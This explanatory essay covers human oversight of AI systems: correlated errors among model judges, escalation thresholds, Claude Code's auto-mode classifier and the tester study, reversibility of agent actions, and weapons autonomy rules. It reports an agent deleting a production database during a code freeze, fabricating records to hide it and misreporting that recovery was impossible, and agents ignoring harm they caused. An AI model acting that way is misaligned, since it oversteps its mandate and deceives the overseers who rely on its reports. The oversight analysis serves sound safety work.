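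A model that agrees with people can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who "Nicola Tesla" was. One answer is just "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a full paragraph that calls Tesla "she" throughout. Every human annotator preferred the paragraph, and so did Mistral-7B. That preference is reasonable, since both answers are poor, but the system would count the agreement as a success even if no one had noticed the mistake.

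The method doesn't require the judges to make different mistakes, because it sets each threshold by comparing their verdicts with human judgments. An error that all three models share still shows up in that comparison. A panel that relies on its members' agreement would miss it.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10%, or 1% of cases. Each is then wrong alone in 9%, so they disagree in 18%. If both are instead wrong in 6% of cases, each is wrong alone in only 4%, so they disagree in 8%. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

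| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If two reviewers each err at rate e and both err on the same case at rate j, they disagree at rate 2(e − j), and the error rate among the cases they agree on is j / (1 − 2(e − j)).

Suppose a perfect human reviewer settles each disagreement for $5 and each remaining error costs $100. With independent errors, the owner pays $900 for reviews and loses $1,000 to errors, for a total of $1,900. With shared errors, the reviews cost only $400 but the errors cost $6,000, for a total of $6,400. Sending all 1,000 cases to a person would cost $5,000, so when errors are shared, reviewing every case is cheaper than reviewing only the disagreements.

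The owner cannot tell from the disagreement rate which situation applies. Two reviewers with independent errors would also disagree in 8% of cases if each were wrong only 4.2% of the time, and about 0.2% of their agreed verdicts would be wrong. A fall in disagreements after an upgrade might mean that the reviewers have improved, or that they now make the same mistakes. To find out, someone has to check cases on which they agreed. In a random sample of 200 such cases, the pair with shared errors would have about 13 wrong verdicts, and the more accurate independent pair would probably have none or one. Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of random full review for their peer-review system because a model's errors tend to recur across papers, unlike one person's slips.

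### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' errors overlap on multiple-choice questions. They used two public sets of results, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's HELM project with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

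| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying architecture, overlapped more in their errors. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using models from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

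These percentages describe what happens when both models are wrong, so they cannot be used directly in the yes-or-no example, which depends on how often both are wrong. Two wrong reviewers always agree when there are only two possible verdicts, but with four possible answers they can choose different wrong ones and visibly disagree. A multiple-choice test therefore gives a disagreement trigger more chances to work than a yes-or-no decision does.

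Some of the overlap may also come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people working independently might choose the same one. The cause makes little difference to the owner of a panel, because both reviewers still accept the wrong answer.

The same thing happens when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated stronger models by marking correct answers as wrong. The overrating tended to be worst for models from the judge's own company.

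*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives to each possible answer. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither paper covers the newest models. The trend suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem of shared errors. But they also make fewer errors, so the number of cases that two of them both get wrong could still fall.

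Picking weak models for the sake of variety may do more harm than good. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used models to rank applicants, and compared the outcomes with human ratings of each applicant's fit for the job. Employers did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models overlapped more than models picked at random. For a review panel, it makes sense to start with accurate models and then measure how often they are wrong together on cases with known answers.

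### Letting the model decide when to escalate

A system can also work without a second reviewer and let the model decide when to ask for help. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, each model first predicted a human decision and then, shown its own prediction, chose whether to act on it or escalate. Besides the hotel, loan and Wikipedia cases, the tasks included predicting which of two films a user had rated higher and, in a supplementary test, which group of people someone thought a self-driving car should save. An error counted four times as much as an escalation, so the right choice was to escalate whenever the chance of being right was below 75%.

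When the experimenters did not give the models an accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy. The experimenters inferred these estimates by finding which stated accuracy would have led to the same rate of escalation. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true averages were between 75% and 80%.

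GPT-5-mini made large errors in estimating its own accuracy on some cases, even though its average estimate of 80% was close to the true figure of 78%. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. In use, it would send people loan decisions it could have handled and act alone on comments it was misjudging.

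A model's size did not predict how cautious it was. The larger Qwen model needed an accuracy of 81% before it acted as often as it escalated, compared with 56% for the smaller one. Of OpenAI's models, the smaller GPT-5-nano was more cautious, with a threshold of 91% compared with 53% for GPT-5-mini.

Telling models how bad an error was compared with an escalation helped some more than others. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, 75.8% when told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. The claim in the paper's introduction that this information alone has no effect is roughly true only of the small Qwen model. Fine-tuning worked best, but only when the model was given an accuracy figure. Without one, and with errors four times as bad as escalations, the fine-tuned model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

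Escalation based on a model's own confidence will miss the cases where the model is confident and wrong. A second reviewer can catch some of these if it doesn't make the same mistake. Simulated annotators fall between these two, since they reveal verdicts that change with the prompt but not mistakes the model makes under every prompt. The experiments don't compare the three triggers on the same cases, so they can't show which catches the most errors for the same number of human reviews. All three need human-checked cases to set the threshold.

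### People disagree about when to step in

Those human checks may be inconsistent. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the record of an AI agent fixing a bug in astropy, an astronomy software package. The agent succeeded after a long struggle, taking 56 actions. The annotators worked alone, using the same written guide, and marked each action where they thought somebody should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what was confusing it.

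The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. With so few marks, chance alone would produce a three-way match only about once in four or five such exercises, so the lack of one is weak evidence of disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.047. The first and second annotators had three marked actions in common, compared with about one expected by chance, while the second and third had none in common.

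The instructions were also hard to follow. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again after being reminded that interventions should be rare.

These results come from one run and three annotators, and the scoring was strict enough that two annotators who saw the same problem but marked neighbouring actions counted as disagreeing. Many of the marks fell in the same late stretch of the run, so the annotators may have agreed that the agent was in trouble but not on when to interrupt. Even so, a trigger trained on one annotator's marks would reproduce that person's habits. Using the third annotator's marks would have produced two and a half times as many interruptions as using the second's.

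Language models were no more consistent when Modgil gave several of them the same guide. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended stepping in. Claude recommended that the agent reconsider at 6 actions in one trial and at 13 in another with the same settings.

### Where people and model judges differ on safety

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared three human judges with two model judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations between customers and automated voice agents. About half the conversations were for a telecoms company and half for a retailer. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. Another, called safety recall, compared the number of confirmations the agent asked for with the number it should have asked for.

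| | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms: irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecoms: safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Retail: irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: safety recall | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The human column comes from one annotator, but the other two also gave the telecoms agent high marks, never below 0.77 on either measure. By the paper's definitions, a high score means safe behaviour, so the models judged the telecoms agent harshly, while the people thought it nearly always asked first. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' description of the people as stricter about safety.

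The researchers trace much of the gap to calls that the agent handed to a human colleague, for example when a customer's SIM card was locked. Handing over was the safe choice, but the models sometimes gave the agent credit for it and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the job. The scoring guide was hard to word unambiguously, and people could rely on their sense of the situation.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost identical average scores in the telecoms conversations. Averages can't show whether the two models also matched case by case. If they did, a panel of the two would have agreed on nearly every safety verdict and called in nobody, despite differing sharply from all three people. Both models come from OpenAI, so shared errors would be unsurprising.

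The people differed more among themselves on how many turns the agent took to recover from an error than on safety. In one set of telecoms conversations, their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns. In retail, people and models differed by a larger factor on how often the agent recovered from errors at all than on safety.

### Error or contested question?

A split between reviewers points to an error when a fact could settle it. For example, a mammogram either shows a cancer or doesn't, and a hotel guest either cancels or turns up. In such cases, the chance of error p and the catch rate h have a clear meaning, and the owner can measure both by waiting for the outcome.

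When the question is which of two summaries is better, the owner can rely only on people's opinions, and one opinion isn't enough. The owner can give several people a sample of the cases where the models disagreed and have them judge each case separately, without seeing the models' verdicts. Tan and colleagues advise collecting human judgments before showing people the model's reasons, which might sway them. If the people mostly agree, the model that disagreed with them has probably made a mistake. If they divide as the models did, the question is contested.

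Jung and colleagues did something similar with 600 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by three to five people. On average, 90% of the people sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, and 82% did when it abstained. So people disagreed more when the system abstained, but a person called in would still usually have given the majority's answer. A typical annotator would differ from the majority in almost one in five of these cases, which limits what one person can add.

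A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which cases people dispute. In one example from the paper, Mistral-7B was confident enough to choose between two summaries of a post about credit cards, but only 60% of the annotators preferred its choice. Controversial subjects also don't always divide annotators. Another example began with the statement that privacy is not a universal right, and every annotator preferred the same reply.

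Results on the moral dilemmas used by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju hint that models' decisions to escalate depend on more than their chance of being right. All six models tested on the dilemmas escalated most of them, from 68% to 98%. Several of these models escalated most things anyway, but the smallest Qwen model usually acted alone on other tasks once its accuracy passed 56%. It still escalated 68% of the dilemmas, even though it was right about 61% of the time.

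The escalation inequality assumes there is a right answer for the reviewer to find, so it no longer applies in its usual form when a question really is contested. Calling in a person may still be worthwhile, because that person can take responsibility for the choice and explain it to those affected. But the outcome will depend on who is called, so the owner has to decide whose judgment should count.

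Settling a recurring dispute case by case is wasteful. In the telecoms conversations, one clear sentence about whether a handover counts as success might have removed many of the differences between people and models. Adding that sentence would revise the mandate, because it changes the standard by which the owner judges the agent, and the person reviewing calls that day may not have the authority to add it.

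Some important questions never cause disagreement because no reviewer raises them. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the conference reviews studied by Tan and colleagues discussed ethics, so their method, which selects aspects on which human judgments vary, never selected ethics for a person to judge. They recommend that the conference decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. Adding ethics to that list added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predicted scores.

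## Coding agents: asking before irreversible commands

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work on a computer. A developer types a request, such as fixing a failing test, and the model responds with an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. The commands run on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, so the agent can delete or overwrite nearly anything the developer could.

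By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the developer for approval before running a command or changing a file. The developer had to approve almost every action, even when an error was unlikely or would have done little harm.

### How developers answer the requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Many users also avoid the requests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks altogether.

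Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, the decline in attention matters less, because it mainly affects harmless requests. However, the survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits.

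Reading each request carefully may not be enough either. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the request hadn't included enough information for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) likewise points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

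### How auto mode works

In auto mode, Anthropic's replacement, a model decides whether to give approval instead of the developer. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although some other uses still began with manual approval.

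Routine actions, such as reading and searching files or editing files inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. Version control (software that records earlier versions) usually lets the developer reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. It checks for effects that are irreversible, destructive or outside the systems the user has marked as trusted, and whether the user authorised them. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the project) and it tries to delete branches from the shared server, the classifier should block it, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

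The classifier works in two steps to balance caution against convenience. A fast filter checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower step reasons through only those the filter flags. Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
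| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the actions that someone should have stopped.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. A dangerous command therefore brings in a second model, and a person has to step in only when the agent and that model keep disagreeing.

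### The August 2026 study

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run, whatever the tester decided.

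The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
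| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that ran a command only if both the tester and the classifier allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. As with the language-model judges, the two reviewers tended to miss the same cases.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have already had a habit of approving everything, and others may not have understood the command. Showing people fewer requests would help with the decline but wouldn't by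 itself make them reliable reviewers.

### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers were also working outside their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. A developer asked to approve deleting their own database may react differently. The study's published summary gives the catch rate but not how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands.

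Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial task, but users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

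The classifier did worse in the earlier test on 52 real cases. It missed 17%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had never mentioned.

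Whether a coding agent should ask before running an irreversible command depends partly on its mandate. A classifier can work out what a command does from the command and its surroundings, but only the user can settle how far a vague request extends. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use) themselves.

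Independent evidence suggests that people can do much better than 13.6% in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, with a plain-language description of what each would do. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the requested ones.

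Yan's result differs greatly from Anthropic's, possibly because Yan's sessions were short, more than a third of the actions went too far, and participants could understand the requests without reading code. The catch rate h seems to depend heavily on what the person sees and how often something is wrong, so a figure from one product shouldn't be applied to another.

Yan's study also shows that reviewers can fail even when the trigger works. For a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. They saw about half as many requests as the first group but did no better, perhaps because the first group's 18 requests weren't enough to tire anyone.

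A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Most participants used the rules to postpone the decision, and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, more than either of the other groups.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But developers can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, which they know, while to judge a command they have to predict what some code will do. Approving a plan also makes the agent's mandate clearer, although the agent can still run a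 harmful command that the plan never mentioned.

### A deletion worth $10

Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files. Deleting them saves $10 in storage, but there is a 1% chance that they include data worth $5,000 that nobody can recover. A human review costs $5. If the agent deletes the files without asking, the average result is $10 minus 1% of $5,000, or a loss of $40.

A perfect reviewer approves the 99% of deletions that are harmless and stops the rest. This earns the owner an average of $9.90 per proposed deletion, or $4.90 after paying $5 for the review. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the bad deletions lets through the other 86.4%, each of which causes a net loss of $4,990. The table gives the average result for each choice, assuming that people never block a harmless deletion.

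| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Delete without asking | −$40.00 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | +$4.90 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | −$38.20 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 5% | −$42.50 |
| Use an automatic check that catches 89% and costs almost nothing | about +$4.40 |
| Keep the files | $0 |

By the escalation inequality, asking is better than deleting without asking if the reviewer catches more than about 10% of the bad deletions. The average tester in Anthropic's study would catch slightly more than that, but a tester late in a long session would catch less. With the late-session tester, the owner would pay $5 for a review that prevents only about $2.50 of harm.

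Meeting the threshold isn't enough to justify the deletion, because the owner can also keep the files. Asking is better than keeping them only if the reviewer catches at least about 90% of the bad deletions. An owner who knows that the reviewer approves nearly everything should therefore forbid this kind of deletion instead of sending it for approval. The automatic check does well in the example mainly because it costs so little, and its result depends on it catching 89% for this kind of command. If it caught 83%, as in the test on 52 real cases, the average would fall to about +$1.40.

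Now suppose the chance of a mistake is still 1%, but a backup exists, so a mistake costs only $20 to fix. Deleting without asking is then worth $10 minus 1% of $20, or $9.80. Asking even a perfect reviewer would roughly halve that value, because the $5 review would prevent only 20 cents of expected harm.

### Keeping options open

The owner can delete the files, keep them for good, or wait to decide. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which was whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. They showed that if the development is permanent and better information will arrive later, the expected benefits of developing now must exceed the expected costs by some margin to justify going ahead. That margin, which they called *quasi-option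 value*, is the value of being able to learn before deciding.

The same thing happens with the files if the data at risk is worth $500 instead of $5,000 and there is no backup. Deleting today is then worth $10 minus 1% of $500, or $5, so it looks worthwhile. Suppose, though, that a colleague who knows what the files contain will be back tomorrow, and keeping the files another day costs $1. If the owner waits, asks the colleague and deletes only harmless files, the average result is $9.90 minus $1, or $8.90. That is $3.90 more than deleting today.

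Waiting is worthwhile only if the owner will learn something in the meantime and the deletion is hard to undo. A developer who approves a request after two seconds without looking into it has learned nothing, so the pause adds no option value. If restoring the files costs only $20, deleting today is worth +$9.80, which is better than waiting, because the owner can delete them now and restore them if the colleague objects.

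### Which actions are irreversible?

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies that run agents to sort actions by impact and reversibility. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the request goes to somebody else or the system falls back on a safe default. The whole process depends on labelling actions correctly.

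A well-known mistake with such a label happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building software with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts programs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, but the agent deleted his production database. According to The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent*, it also generated fake user records to hide what had happened. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

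A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim that nobody could restore the data (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026). Replit then had the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about restoring data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, checkpoints capture the project's files and any connected databases.

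In this case, the agent called a reversible action irreversible, and a user who believed it would have lost the data for no reason. Agents also make the opposite mistake. In 68% of the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In one, it reported no problems right after erasing a file. An agent's own account is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to call in a human, and the system that holds the backups is a better source of information about what it can restore.

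The Replit deletion also shows that reversibility is not enough to decide when an agent should ask first. Replit could undo the deletion, so a trigger limited to irreversible actions would have let it through. The deletion was wrong because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, so it was outside the agent's mandate regardless of the backups. A written instruction also depends on the agent following it, which is one reason for the signed limits on payment agents discussed later.

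Even a person who knows a command well may not be able to label it reversible or irreversible without knowing the state of the system. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a saved version. It does little harm if the developer has saved everything, but otherwise it destroys the unsaved work. Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current status before it judges commands of this kind. Sending code to a server is routine if the server is private but hard to take back if it is public. A fixed list of dangerous commands will therefore get some cases wrong.

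Models label tools inconsistently when they work from descriptions alone. Yan had a Claude model sort software tools by what they could do, such as delete, send or spend. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. In a simulation of rules that banned one type of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped.

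These difficulties affect the best-known estimate of how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) from companies that build agents on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If that figure is right, an agent that had to ask a human before every irreversible action would ask about only one action in 125. But Claude supplied the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The researchers also counted calls separately and could not link them into sequences, so the figure may leave out series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. The sample gives extra weight to software agents that make many small edits, and an agent that mostly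 sends messages would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

A modest rate of labelling errors would undo much of the saving in attention. Suppose 80 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, and a labeller recognises 95% of them but also flags 2% of the reversible ones. The developer gets about 274 requests, only 76 of them for irreversible actions, and the other four irreversible actions go ahead unseen. That is still far fewer than 10,000 requests, but nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be false, and people learn to click through warnings that are so often wrong.

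Irreversible outcomes are much more common among mishaps than among actions in general. Among the cases in Zhong and colleagues' reports where the chance of recovery was known, 40% involved total or partial loss that nobody could repair, 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so the irreparable share of all mistakes is probably below 40%.

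### Undo, backups and delays

Asking uses people's attention, so it can be cheaper to make the action reversible. In the deletion example, a backup that cuts the cost of a mistake from $5,000 to $20 is worth buying for up to $9.80, and it is better than a perfect reviewer if it costs less than $4.90. These figures assume that every restore works. If one in ten fails and the data is lost, the average gain from deleting falls from $9.80 to about $4.80 before paying for the backup.

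Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, around this idea. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. The user answers fewer questions along the way and reviews the actual changes at the end.

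The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program meant to check the code's style also deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight projects. Without it, Claude Code did the damage in ten and stopped to ask the user in the other. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

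In the other three cases, the agent detected the changes but treated them as part of the task. In one case, a deployment script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. YoloFS had kept the original, so a user could still reject the deletion. But the experiment didn't test whether users would notice the deletion at the final review, and someone who skims individual requests may also skim a list of 50 changed files. A longer recovery period would give users another chance to restore the files when their absence causes a problem.

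A delay can give people time to cancel actions that cannot otherwise be undone. An email program can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, and a storage system can move deleted files to a bin and empty it a month later. In the meantime, a customer complaint or a program failure may reveal the mistake. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Even a short delay would help in most such cases, although people can report only the losses they know about.

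A consultant quoted by IT Brew used a similar arrangement for a cleaning company. One agent updated job records from forms that employees uploaded, and a mistake could overwrite a good record and affect what people were paid. He added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and other signs of overwriting. If it finds a problem, it notifies an employee who can undo the change, so people spend time only on specific problems.

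A *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and services an agent can reach, reduces the damage a command can do but can't undo it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, cite Anthropic's figure that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. An agent can still delete files inside the sandbox, so anything the owner can't risk losing has to be kept out of it. If the sandbox is too restrictive, legitimate commands fail and the approval requests return.

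Restoring a snapshot doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks the user when a command first tries to open files outside the project, such as login keys in the home directory. The user can turn the answer into a rule for later attempts. Bank transfers and anything else that leaves the owner's systems are also difficult to reverse. Undo can handle most changes to local files, so human approval can be kept for the smaller number of actions that reach other people or reveal a secret.

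### A limited supply of attention

Even that smaller number can be too many for one person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. In this model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

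Turan applied this to 125 agent actions. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Raising the threshold reduces the fatigue of reviewing harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones skip review. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that went ahead.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard escalates everything |
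|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was worse than escalating all but the actions that seemed safest. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the model shows how more oversight could reduce safety but not where the limit lies for real developers. The best shares of actions to escalate are also far too high for ordinary use. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous or needing approval, whereas most commands in real work are harmless.

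There is also no agreement on which actions belong in the queue. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. One labelled 87 of the actions safe, and another labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

Anthropic's August study provides the human measurements that the model lacks, at least for one setting. The testers' catch rate fell with the number of requests, as Turan assumed, but it started at about 17% instead of 100%. If that is typical, the owner would miss most problems even at the start, and rationing requests would achieve less than the model suggests. Requests would have to become clearer first, because saving a reviewer's energy doesn't help if they can't interpret the command.

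### Watching instead of approving

Many developers have dealt with the volume of requests by moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

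Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The agent also stops to ask, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers did not establish whether it stops at the right moments.

A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. These figures come from before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic promotes that mode as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption.

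Interrupting an agent works well when it is slowly going in the wrong direction, because the developer can reverse the last few changes. It doesn't help when a command deletes a database in under a second. A developer who now watches the agent instead of approving each action therefore still needs something that stops irreversible commands before they run, such as a classifier, a sandbox or an approval request that the developer will actually read.

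## Weapons: human judgment before lethal force

A missile strike that kills people can't be undone, unlike the deletion of a database that has a backup, and that seems an obvious reason to require a person's approval first. In missile defence, however, the crew may have a minute or less to decide, and waiting can be as irreversible as firing because the crew may die if the missile is real. A coding agent can wait for approval before deleting files because the files will still be there.

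### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop them but doesn't have to approve each target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

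Human judgment over the use of force doesn't require approval of every shot, because a person can exercise it before the shooting starts. For example, a ship's captain might switch on a defensive gun for an hour, in a known area, to shoot at incoming missiles. If twenty missiles approach the ship at once, an operator who has to approve each interception may not get through them in time. In a 2018 paper for a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the United States said that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the context and that human judgment doesn't have to mean manual control.

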